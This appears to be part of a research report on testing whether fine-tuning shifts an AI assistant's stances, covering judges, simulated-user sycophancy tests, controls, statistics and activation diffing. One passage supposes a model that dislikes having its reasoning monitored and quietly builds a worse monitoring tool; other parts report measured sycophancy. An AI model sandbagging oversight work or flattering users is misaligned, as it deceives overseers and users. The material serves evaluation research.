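First-token probabilities are usable only if the original and fine-tuned models both put most of their probability on the listed options. When these probabilities disagree with the sampled replies, the tester should read some of the replies, looking for refusals, stock openings and reasoning that has changed direction. If only the probabilities have changed, the company can report a change in leaning that customers don't yet see. The company should act on the replies if only they have changed, because the assistant is already giving customers different answers.

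## Measuring stance in open-ended writing, conversation and decisions

Customers who bring up crime with the accounting assistant are more likely to ask for a draft, argue with a reply they dislike, or give it a task where an opinion could affect the result. They seldom list two options for it to choose from. Forced choices and token probabilities don't reliably predict what the assistant does when it writes, argues or carries out such tasks, so the company has to test those situations directly.

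### Writing tasks

Ahead of the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026) tested six models on requests that resemble ordinary use. They took 107 policy propositions, such as introducing an aviation tax, from three popular questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. They combined each proposition with 77 writing templates from IssueBench, an earlier collection based on real users' requests for essays, blog posts and similar texts. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in total.

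Varied tasks are useful because a model may refuse to write a persuasive social-media post but agree to write a policy memo on the same issue. A model can also look neutral on a general left–right scale but write like an environmentalist about climate and take a hard line on gang violence.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often, and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. After Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, although the Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models.

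Direct requests for voting advice can give a different impression. According to a University of Copenhagen news release, *Researchers* (2026), popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for. The country and the method also differ, so the type of request may not fully explain the contrast. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model's voting advice predicts what it will write about a particular policy.

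Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) notes that the models in the Swedish study largely followed instructions to argue for or against a proposal. The neutral framing is therefore the most useful one for comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions of the accounting assistant will probably argue for shorter sentences if a customer tells them to, so a change of opinion would hardly be visible. The one-sided framings are better for checking whether the fine-tuned model has become less willing to argue for one side than for the other.

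The company needs far fewer texts than the Swedish study, but it has to choose between more prompts and more replies to each prompt. Let $n$ be the number of prompts and $k$ the number of replies that each model gives to each prompt. If the true shift varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and repeated measurements on one prompt vary with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the standard error of the average shift is

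$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}}$$

If $\sigma_p = 0.15$ and $\sigma_r = 0.20$ on a stance scale from 0 to 1, the standard error with 20 prompts and five replies per prompt is 0.039. Increasing to fifty replies per prompt only reduces it to 0.034. Using 100 prompts with one reply each reduces it to 0.025, with the same total number of replies as the first design.

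Repeated replies to one prompt aren't independent evidence about a topic. Graham and colleagues therefore averaged the five replies to each prompt and resampled whole prompts 10,000 times to calculate their confidence intervals. A company that uses several templates for each proposition should resample whole propositions, because the stances in an essay and a blog post about cash bail are likely to be correlated.

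### Scoring the replies

Graham and colleagues told their judge model to look for implicit signals, such as what a reply emphasises or omits, whether it attributes problems to individual choices or to social systems, and its attitude to tradition. This lets the judge detect a political lean even in a reply about food or hobbies.

The judge's scale, which runs from 0 to 100 before rescaling, has no separate code for a refusal. A score of 50 means "genuinely neutral or balanced", but a refusal or a paragraph of nonsense could also end up there. A safer procedure keeps these cases apart:

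1. Mix the replies from both models in random order, without labels.
2. Have the judge put each reply into one category: takes a side, balanced, refusal or incoherent.
3. Have it quote the words that support its choice, then score the stance of the replies that take a side. Record unreadable judge output as missing.
4. Ask people to score a random sample without seeing the judge's scores.
5. Report the share of replies in each category next to the average stance score.

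*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-BIAS-BENCH, a conversation test in which a judge labels a reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal and has to cite evidence from it. A reply counts as neutral only if it discusses both sides in substance.

Filtering answers by coherence can also remove some just for being short. Wu and colleagues checked their models for malicious answers by having GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which kept nonsense out of the count. But the belief-trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 74 and 81 for coherence, compared with 92 for the original model, because they answered in short first-person sentences. A stricter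 cut-off would have excluded many of these answers for being brief. Testers should read some of the replies that a coherence rule removes.

People need to score replies from both models, because a judge's errors may change when the model's style does. If the judge's average error is $b_0$ on the starting model's replies and $b_1$ on the fine-tuned model's, then

$$\Delta_{\text{judge}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + (b_1 - b_0)$$

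If a judge scores every response slightly too far left, the error cancels when we compare scores from before and after fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning makes the assistant write like a finance director, and the judge associates that style with the right, the judge's scores will shift rightward even if every recommendation is the same.

Suppose the difference between the human and judge scores for a reply has a standard deviation of 0.15. If people score 100 replies from each model, the tester can estimate $b_1 - b_0$ to within about 0.04. That is precise enough to confirm a shift of 0.20, but not one of 0.05, which is roughly what training on balanced economics produced.

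### Agreement between judges

Because GPT-4.1 was judging its own replies and those of its fine-tuned copies, Graham and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same replies again. From each judge's scores, they calculated how far nine fine-tuned copies had shifted in each of 19 categories, for a total of 171 shifts. The correlations with GPT-4.1's results were between 0.98 and 0.99. GPT-4.1's scores showed 121 detectable shifts. With each of the other judges, at least 97% of these shifts had the same direction, and between 80% and 93% were still detectable. When the direction differed, the shift calculated from the other judge's scores was within 0.01 of zero.

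This is strong evidence that the main result doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4.1. It is weaker evidence about the size of the shifts, since a judge that halved every shift would still have a correlation of 1. For the copy trained on balanced economics, the average shift was −0.05 with GPT-4.1 and −0.02 with Claude Sonnet 5, and the number of categories with a detectable shift fell from ten to seven.

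Including copies trained in opposite directions also raises the correlation between judges. Suppose one judge gives half the categories a shift of −0.2 and the other half +0.2, and a second judge gives the same figures plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. Their correlation will be about 0.98, even though the second judge's ranking of the categories within each half is random.

The judges could also share the same mistakes. GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, and all four judges learned from broadly similar text and followed the same instructions. Under those instructions, an emphasis on systemic explanations counts as left-leaning. A copy trained on the HR dataset might use similar structural explanations in answers about crime and score further left without recommending anything different. All four judges could agree on that score, and it would be correct by the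 definition in their instructions. A company that cares mainly about what the assistant recommends should score the recommendation separately from the explanation.

Agreement is lower on single replies. Nogueira and colleagues had four judges classify the last reply in each of 300 conversations. Any two judges agreed on 78% to 90% of the replies, and all four agreed on 70%. Grok 4.2 classified 21% of the replies as neutral, compared with 10% to 13% for the other judges. When the usual judge, Qwen3.5-397B, repeated the task with slightly different instructions, it changed its verdict on 8% of the replies. Many such errors cancel when verdicts are averaged over a whole topic, so a judge's average is more reliable than its verdict on a single reply.

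### Conversations with a simulated user

In LLM-BIAS-BENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who talks to an assistant in Brazilian Portuguese for five turns about a claim, such as "abortion should be decriminalised". The 38 topics include political issues, scientific findings and philosophical questions. The user supports the claim, opposes it or is undecided. In direct conversations, the user asks for the assistant's opinion and presses harder each time. In indirect ones, the user debates the topic with the assistant without asking for its opinion. Qwen3.5-397B then judges the assistant's last reply.

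Nogueira and colleagues call an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it ends up agreeing both with a user who supports a claim and with one who opposes it. Across 13 assistants, the median share of sycophantic topics was 50% in direct conversations and 79% in debates. These medians differ by a factor of about 1.6, although the paper describes the difference as two- to threefold. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34% in direct conversations to 95% in debates, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10% in both and Kimi K2 was slightly less sycophantic in debates.

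The sycophancy label is a poor measure of a stance shift because it ignores how the assistant answers the undecided user. A model could support shorter prison sentences in that conversation before fine-tuning and oppose them afterwards, but get the same label both times if it still agrees with users who take a side. The company should compare the verdicts for each kind of user separately.

The test should also have the judge score every turn. When Nogueira and colleagues did this for 289 conversations, the verdict stayed the same from start to finish in only 31.5% of them. In direct conversations with a user who took a side, the share of replies matching that side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the last. If fine-tuning makes an assistant start agreeing with the user in the second turn instead of the fifth, a score for the final turn alone will miss the change, even though it affects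 the many customers who stop after two turns.

Conversations are a noisy way to measure opinion. Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 of them twice with identical settings and got the same verdict both times in only 79%. A company that holds one conversation per topic with a model before and after fine-tuning should expect about a fifth of the verdicts to differ even if fine-tuning had no effect. Testing the starting model twice would show how much disagreement to expect, and holding several conversations on each topic would reduce it.

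The simulated user responds to what the assistant writes, so the fine-tuned model may face different arguments from those the starting model faced. The choice of user model also matters, particularly when the assistant already has a position. As the simulated user, Claude Opus 4.6 dislodged such positions in 71% of conversations and the small model Sabiazinho-4 in 59%. When the assistant started out neutral, the figures were 84% and 77%. The company should keep the same user model throughout. It could also replay a fixed set of user messages to both assistants, though the conversations would be somewhat less realistic.

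### Stable and unstable topics

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) used fixed arguments of this kind to test 12 models on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass. Each model received each statement alone, with a supporting argument and with a counter-argument. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. The models gave open-ended replies at a temperature of 0, and a separate classifier labelled each reply as agreement or disagreement. A stance counts as stable if the model keeps it when given the arguments, and as unstable if the model reverses it.

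Models were apparently easier to argue out of positions that didn't fit their general lean. Models that leaned left overall took right-leaning positions on 27.6% of the topics, and about 62% of those positions were unstable, compared with 48% of their left-leaning ones. Among models that leaned right, 62% of left-leaning positions were unstable, compared with 32% of right-leaning ones.

Most available models lean left, so Kabir and colleagues made right-leaning ones by fine-tuning some of them on about 2,000 partisan preference examples. They found that when fine-tuning or a prompt pushed a model towards the opposite ideology, its stable stances tended to stay the same, while its unstable ones were more likely to change. A company could therefore test how stable its starting model's stances are before training, then look for shifts on the unstable topics afterwards.

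Such a list would help, but it has limits. The fine-tuning data were openly partisan and aimed at reversing the model's ideology, so the result doesn't establish that the same topics would shift after training on cash flow. A simpler explanation may also account for much of the pattern. Suppose fine-tuning lowers support by 15 percentage points on every topic. Support of 60% would fall to 45%, reversing the model's usual position, while support of 90% would fall to 75%, leaving that position unchanged. The opinion near the middle would look much less resistant, even though both moved equally. Kabir and colleagues also found that repeated answers varied more in meaning on unstable topics, which fits this explanation.

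The classifier could also make some stances look less stable than they are. It had only two labels, agreement and disagreement, so a reply that discussed both sides could switch label after a small change in emphasis. When comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, the company should measure how far each opinion moves, including on the topics that looked stable.

### From beliefs to decisions

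A change in a model's opinions may also affect what it decides to do. Wu and colleagues tested this with the copies they had trained on reactions expressing beliefs about the self. For most tasks, they predicted in advance which of three pairs of opposed beliefs would have the largest effect. They then compared the copy trained on the negative belief with the copy trained on the positive one, across five sets of adapters from three models.

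The table gives five of the 17 measures. The effects are in percentage points, and each range covers the five sets. A positive number means the negative belief made the response more likely.

| Response | Pair expected to matter most | Effect of that pair | Effects of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | Worthless and worthy | −15.3 to −6.9 | −7.9 to −0.6 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Incapable and capable | +6.8 to +15.8 | −0.6 to +7.4 |
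| Stopping after hearing that an answer is wrong | Incapable and capable | +9.2 to +13.9 | +0.1 to +12.5 |
| Expecting bad treatment from others | Unlovable and lovable | +11.6 to +14.7 | +8.1 to +12.3 |
| Accepting an unfavourable division | Worthless and worthy | −18.5 to −0.2 | −26.1 to −1.1 |

The predictions about needs and "I don't know" held in every set. In the needs task, the speaker wanted something such as rest or fair treatment, and "worthless" copies gave less probability to replies that expressed that need. The "incapable" copy of Qwen3-8B gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3%, compared with 3.6% for the "capable" copy, on factual questions that both copies answered correctly when "I don't know" was not an option.

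Several other predictions failed. Copies with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often than copies with negative beliefs, and the difference was largest for the "incapable" and "capable" pair. No belief consistently changed how often models went along with a user's wrong answer. Training on "unlovable" led models to expect worse treatment from others, but the other negative beliefs had nearly the same effect. Negative beliefs in general also lowered stated confidence and trust.

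Testing only one model could easily have misled the researchers. After a user objected, "incapable" copies of Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers 11 to 47 percentage points more often than "capable" copies, depending on the random training seed. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points.

All the behavioural tasks compared the probabilities of prepared responses, so they are closer to multiple-choice decisions than to real work. A model that usually gives "I'll stop here" a higher probability than another attempt might still finish a long job when it has tools and time.

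### Stated opinions and actions

Wu and colleagues also gave the trained copies of two models standard questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness, self-efficacy and neuroticism. The ratings became more positive or negative as expected, but they were poor at identifying which belief a copy had learned. In Llama-3.1-8B, the questionnaire that matched the trained pair never showed the largest change, although that model's "I don't know" answers did identify the "incapable" and "capable" pair. Scoring the questionnaires by the likelihood of the answers identified two of the three pairs, so the poor results were partly due to the original scoring method. Wu and colleagues also cite *The Personality Illusion* (2026), which found that models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behaviour.

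A model's stated opinions can also differ from its behaviour on political subjects. Nogueira and colleagues classified each assistant's responses on a topic twice, once when a user asked for its opinion and once in a debate. The two classifications differed on 24% to 74% of topics, depending on the assistant. Some of this is noise, because each classification combines three verdicts. If each verdict has a 79% chance of recurring, and the errors are independent, all three will recur only about half the time. A low figure doesn't necessarily show that an assistant has consistent opinions. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, mainly because it mirrored the user in both kinds of conversation.

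Stated opinions seem to predict decisions best when the decision is close in meaning to the question, the setting is similar and nobody argues back. For example, doubting one's ability is closely related to answering "I don't know". A belief about competence or worth is a poor guide to whether a model will accept a bad deal, because that decision also involves money, fairness and a wish to avoid conflict. A company therefore shouldn't use an assistant's essay on prisons to predict how the assistant will treat a customer with a criminal record.

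Stated preferences can also depend heavily on how a tester elicits them. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained a model to claim that it was conscious and studied the preferences that emerged. Graham and colleagues later used this work to compare fine-tuning with prompting. The fine-tuned model scored 31.5% on average across the items. A model without this fine-tuning scored 27.4% with five of the training examples in its prompt and 82.3% with a prompt that assigned it a persona. A tester who used the persona prompt to estimate the effect of the training would have greatly overestimated it.

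A high score on such a test would not show what the model does when a preference conflicts with its work. Suppose a model says it would rather not have its reasoning monitored. A tester could ask it to build a monitoring tool, then ask for an equally difficult tool with another purpose, and compare their quality.

Counting refusals would miss a model that accepted both requests but did one of them badly without saying so. If the monitoring tool were consistently worse across many such pairs, that would be good evidence that the task's purpose affected the work, but weaker evidence that the model's stated preference was the cause.

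The accounting company could adapt this method to criminal justice. Suppose a customer uses the assistant to score applications for small-business grants from 0 to 10. The company writes pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant has an old conviction for shoplifting. If $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the average scores from the starting and fine-tuned models, the change in how the assistant treats the conviction is

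$$D = \big[g_1(\text{conviction}) - g_1(\text{none})\big] - \big[g_0(\text{conviction}) - g_0(\text{none})\big]$$

If the starting model's average scores are 6.8 with a conviction and 7.0 without, and the fine-tuned model's are 5.9 and 6.9, then $D$ is −0.8. A general tendency to give lower scores would cancel out of $D$. The assistant may never mention the conviction in its written reasons, so the company should compare the scores even if the reasons look the same as before.

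## Separating an opinion shift from other effects of training

The grant-scoring test cancels out one side effect of fine-tuning, a general tendency to give lower scores. Most stance measurements have no such safeguard. A before-and-after difference reflects every effect of training on the score, including changes in how the model formats its answers, how confident and coherent it is, and how readily it gives an opinion. To attribute a shift to the content of the training data, a tester needs to compare the fine-tuned model with something other than the starting model.

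### Side effects that look like opinions

| Side effect | How it can look like a shift | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The model copies a layout or favours one option's position | Both option orders, and a neutral control trained on answers in the same format |
| Confidence | Answers move away from the middle, or towards it | A comparison of each question's shift with its starting score |
| Coherence | Random errors pull extreme scores towards the middle | A neutral control trained on answers of the same length, and a reading of some replies |
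| Readiness to state opinions | Hedged replies become one-sided and reveal a lean the model already had | A separate count of balanced replies, and a control trained on firm but non-political answers |

Confidence is the easiest to check with arithmetic. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of left-leaning answers to a question before and after training, a tester can fit a line across all the questions:

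$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, a share of 60% becomes 69% and a share of 40% becomes 31%. The model now chooses the side it already favoured more often, so on a topic where it started left of centre, it will seem to have moved left. If $a$ is not zero, the model's answers have shifted even on questions where they were evenly split. Random error in the starting scores makes the estimate of $b$ too small, so the method works best with option probabilities or many replies per question.

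Readiness to state opinions is harder to control for. In Terry's sports experiment, the copies explained their new ratings so incoherently that it was unclear whether the ratings were opinions at all. A control model trained on equally firm non-political preferences would have helped. Non-political preferences are hard to find, as the country-music result shows, but preferences about spreadsheet layouts would probably work.

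### The neutral control

A neutral control should match the fine-tuned model in everything except the stance of the data: the same starting model, the same number and length of examples, the same settings and random seeds. If $M_C$ is the control, the effect of the stance is

$$[\bar s(M_1) - \bar s(M_0)] - [\bar s(M_C) - \bar s(M_0)] = \bar s(M_1) - \bar s(M_C)$$

The starting model drops out. The tester still needs it to measure the total change, which is what customers will notice.

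For each training situation, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write six replies that expressed a belief and one that was emotionally neutral. They then trained three models on the neutral replies, with three seeds each. This training raised the share of "worthy" choices by 24.4 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 13.9 in Qwen3-8B and 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B. The increase in Llama is larger than the 22.0 points by which training on a belief raised that belief on average. This may be because a calm reaction to something like a late bus sounds like it comes from someone who feels secure.

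Neutral training moved choices towards the positive beliefs. Copies trained on "worthy" replies chose that belief even more often, by 5.0 to 16.7 points over the neutral copies. A tester who compared them only with the starting model would have attributed the whole rise to the belief. The same comparison understates the effect of the negative replies, because neutral training moved choices in the opposite direction.

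In each of the three models, the belief-trained copy scored higher on its belief than the neutral copy with the same seed in all 18 pairings of a belief and a seed. The average over the six beliefs doesn't need this comparison with a neutral copy, because a model picks exactly one of the six replies. Whatever neutral training adds to some beliefs it takes from the others, so any side effect common to all six copies cancels out of the average. The accounting company has only one dataset and one copy, so side effects don't cancel. Its control might be a few hundred answers about reconciling accounts and filing invoices, written in the same tone as the pricing advice.

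The measured shift depends on whether the baseline is the original GPT-4.1 or a copy trained on balanced economics answers, and either is a valid choice. Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 by −0.05. The right-trained copy shifted by −0.20 and the left-trained copy by +0.20 relative to the original model. Those shifts become −0.15 and +0.25 relative to the copy trained on balanced answers.

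A good neutral control can show that the data, rather than the process of fine-tuning, caused a shift, but not which feature of the data caused it. For example, the neutral replies in the belief experiment also lacked emotion, so comparing opposite beliefs is a better way to rule out strong feeling as the cause.

### The few-shot baseline

Some of a fine-tuned model's behavior would also appear if the starting model only saw the training examples in its prompt. A few-shot baseline measures this by giving the starting model a few of those examples and then asking the test questions, without changing its parameters.

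Graham and colleagues put five random question-and-answer pairs from a training set into GPT-4.1's system prompt, presented as its own earlier answers. The prompt told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". This instruction gives prompting a better chance of matching fine-tuning, so the comparison is conservative. The researchers repeated the test with five different draws of examples. They call the extra shift from fine-tuning, beyond what prompting produces, *amplification*.

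| Economics answers | New economics questions: prompt | New economics questions: fine-tuning | Ten other topics: prompt | Ten other topics: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Left-leaning | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

On economics itself, five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning on 200 did. On the other topics, right-leaning examples had almost no effect on average, while left-leaning ones produced about three quarters of the fine-tuning shift. In three of the ten categories, including criminal justice, the left-leaning prompt had about as much effect as fine-tuning.

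Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting, which takes little compute, to preview which way fine-tuning will move a model. This could have been badly misleading for the accounting company's question, because right-leaning examples in the prompt moved answers on criminal justice left by an average of 0.07 over the five draws, while training on the same dataset moved them right by about 0.3.

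Prompting may have side effects of its own. Putting examples from the classical-music dataset in the prompt also moved GPT-4.1 left on other topics, by about 0.11, although the copy fine-tuned on that dataset moved slightly right. Perhaps any set of opinionated examples makes GPT-4.1 more likely to express the leftward lean it already has. Comparing the two economics prompts with each other cancels any such shift they share. The two prompts produced opinions 0.16 apart on other topics, and the two fine-tuned copies were 0.40 apart, so by this measure prompting reproduced about 40% of the effect of fine-tuning.

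Five examples are also far fewer than 200. Wu and colleagues tried longer prompts, up to a persona description plus 32 training examples. The best prompt for each model shifted its choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points, compared with 14 to 24 for training. But the description included some of the patterns the test measures, and the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the results.

A few-shot baseline, which puts training examples in the starting model's prompt, can show that the model already associates the training answers with opinions on other subjects. Training may still change those opinions even if the prompt doesn't.

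### How certain the difference is

Suppose the company asks both models the same 100 questions about criminal justice and calculates the change in each answer. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of their mean is $0.30/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$, and the 95% interval is about ±0.06. A measured shift of −0.10 would have an interval from −0.16 to −0.04.

Pairing the answers by question makes the interval much narrower here. If the company gave each model a different set of 100 questions, and scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35, the interval would widen to about ±0.10 and the same shift would be borderline statistically significant.

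As with the writing tasks, extra replies help less than extra questions. Suppose the company collected five replies per question from each model, and the 0.30 combines a standard deviation of 0.24 between questions with 0.18 from chance in the replies. Fifty replies per question would narrow the interval to ±0.048, while 200 questions with five replies each would narrow it to ±0.042.

These intervals treat the fine-tuned model as fixed. That is right if the company only wants to know about the copy it plans to release. To learn whether its dataset causes the shift, it has to train several copies with different random seeds, since the seed affects the order of the examples and an adapter's initial values. With $n$ questions and $R$ training runs, the standard error is roughly

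$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{R}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation between questions, including chance in the replies, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation between runs. The table uses an invented $\sigma_t$ of 0.04.

| Questions | Replies per question | Training runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | ±0.09 |
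| 400 | 5 | 1 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | ±0.07 |
| 400 | 5 | 4 | ±0.05 |

With one run, the interval cannot be narrower than ±0.08, however many questions are used. Four runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma_t$, so the real intervals should be somewhat wider than these. The neutral control needs several runs for the same reason.

Resampling avoids having to assume a formula:

1. Draw training runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
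2. Draw questions in the same way, keeping both models' answers to each question together.
3. Calculate the mean shift.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Wu and colleagues found an average shift of 23.1 points in Gemma-4-31B. The interval widened from 18.6–27.4 when they resampled only questions to 12.4–32.9 when they also resampled the trained copies. Because that model had one copy per belief, the extra width reflects differences between beliefs as well as chance in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, three seeds gave similar average shifts of 23.3, 22.2 and 20.6 points.

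Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 once on each dataset, and their intervals cover only variation between prompts. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain shifts of 0.20 in opposite directions, but it could more plausibly explain the −0.05 shift from the balanced data.

Testing many topics creates another problem. If nothing has changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

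$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. Suppose ten topics give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and five above 0.05. Five topics pass without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni.

Wu and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 51 combinations of behaviour and belief pair. They warn that the results are optimistic because the p-values reflect only variation between questions, and they put more weight on whether an effect recurred in other sets of copies. In the judge comparison by Graham and colleagues, about nine of the 171 shifts would have counted as detectable by chance if no opinions had moved. The actual count was 121, so chance is unlikely to explain the broad result, though it could explain a single small shift in one category.

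An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that nothing changed, since a result of −0.02 ± 0.06 is also compatible with a shift of −0.08. To claim no meaningful change, the company should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin on either side of zero. Wu and colleagues set a margin of five points. Training with compressed 4-bit weights changed their result in one model by −1.1 points, with a 90% interval of −2.8 to 0.6, so they could treat the two versions as equivalent.

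### Following stance through several stages of training

A company compares one model before and after one round of training, but developers put a base model through several rounds to make it an assistant. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured stance repeatedly along the way. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, took five replies to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that a reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. If $v_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$, the drift magnitude between the start and end of a stage is

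$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start})$$

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before $v_s$ comes within the 95% interval of its highest or lowest value. It means little when the magnitude is small, because $v_s$ is then already near its extreme at the beginning.

Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early in training. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised neutral replies about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised neutral replies by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

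A base model has barely learned to answer questions, so some of the early change in its answers is probably the model learning to reply like a chatbot. The difference between the two datasets is better evidence of an opinion shift, because both train the model to answer. But much of that difference is between hedging and agreeing, which is closer to a change in how readily the model states an opinion than to a change of side.

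Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on two standard preference datasets and reported "minimal to no value drift". That description is too strong, because on one of the datasets support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. Most other changes were smaller. The researchers say values changed little because the preferred and rejected replies usually take similar stances and differ in style.

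One test used pairs of replies written to take opposite sides. When the supportive reply was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the opinions in the data instead. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave opposing answers. They paraphrased half the questions for training and kept the rest for testing. Eleven versions of the data ranged from 0% to 100% of answers from the first group. Three base models went through supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt), or by both in either order. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the answers that match each group's majority, the score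 is

$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so Liu and colleagues had no usable score from before training. They could still compare models trained on different mixtures of two groups' answers, because every mixture had the same questions and number of examples. The models exaggerated the imbalance in the data on the trained questions. The shift was smaller on untrained questions, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. The untrained questions also concern disagreements between the two groups and may share topics with the training data, so they are an easier test than asking about crime after training on economics.

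Part of the effect also came from a preference for certain option numbers. Reversing the order of the options on the trained questions mostly reversed the direction of the result. In the religion data, the first group's majority answer had the higher number on 67% of the trained questions, so a habit of choosing high numbers could look like a religious opinion. Comparing with the 50% mixture doesn't correct for this habit, because it changes with the mixture just as an opinion would.

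The researchers repeated the party experiment with three seeds. The standard deviation of $A$ on the trained questions was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and training sequence. With a standard deviation of 0.076, two single runs could differ by about 0.2 by chance. The difference between one-sided mixtures is much larger, but small differences between training methods may be due to chance.

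In both studies, supervised fine-tuning pulled models towards the stances in their training data. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of it, on a roughly even mixture of stances, restored balance in all eleven Llama copies they tried, however partisan. DPO preserved some of the earlier stance in both studies. Balanced DPO data left the Llama copies close to their earlier stances, and Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO moved models only partway towards a stance they had rarely expressed.

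In reinforcement learning, Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO barely moved the model's stances, even when the training replies took opposing stances, while Liu and colleagues found that GRPO clearly did. The most likely reason is that PPO penalised departures from the earlier model, whereas Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero in GRPO. Bhatia and colleagues also saw larger drifts from PPO when they weakened the penalty.

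In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had Llama copies with opposite preferences answer questions from mathematics, general-knowledge and common-sense tests, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models differed in the same direction as their teachers on opinion questions they weren't trained on, by an average of 1.0 to 3.8 points depending on the model. The company therefore shouldn't let its fine-tuned assistant write the answers for a neutral control, even if they are only about arithmetic.

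## Finding shifts that no prepared question asks about

Suppose the accounting company has asked its assistant hundreds of questions about crime, immigration and the environment and found no shift. The assistant may still have changed its opinions on vaccination or private schools, because a questionnaire can only reveal shifts in the categories its writers chose. Graham and colleagues found that a model trained on food-safety answers changed most on architecture, a topic few people would think to ask it about.

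*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about standard tests in general, which detect only what their designers set out to measure. Model diffing means comparing two models without fixing the questions first. Perplexity differencing, described earlier, is one example. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the aim as finding "unknown unknowns" and likens the process to the way programmers review the changes between two versions of a program.

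### Comparing activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning changes these activations even on text unrelated to the training data. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester runs both models over 10,000 samples of ordinary text and records the activations $h$ halfway through the network for the first five tokens.
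2. At each token position $j$, the tester subtracts the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the $N$ samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_{n,j}^{M_1} - h_{n,j}^{M_0}\right)$$

3. To turn this difference into words, the tester inserts it into a prompt whose pattern makes a model repeat a word, and records which words come out.
4. The tester also adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, which is called steering, and reads the replies.

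For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

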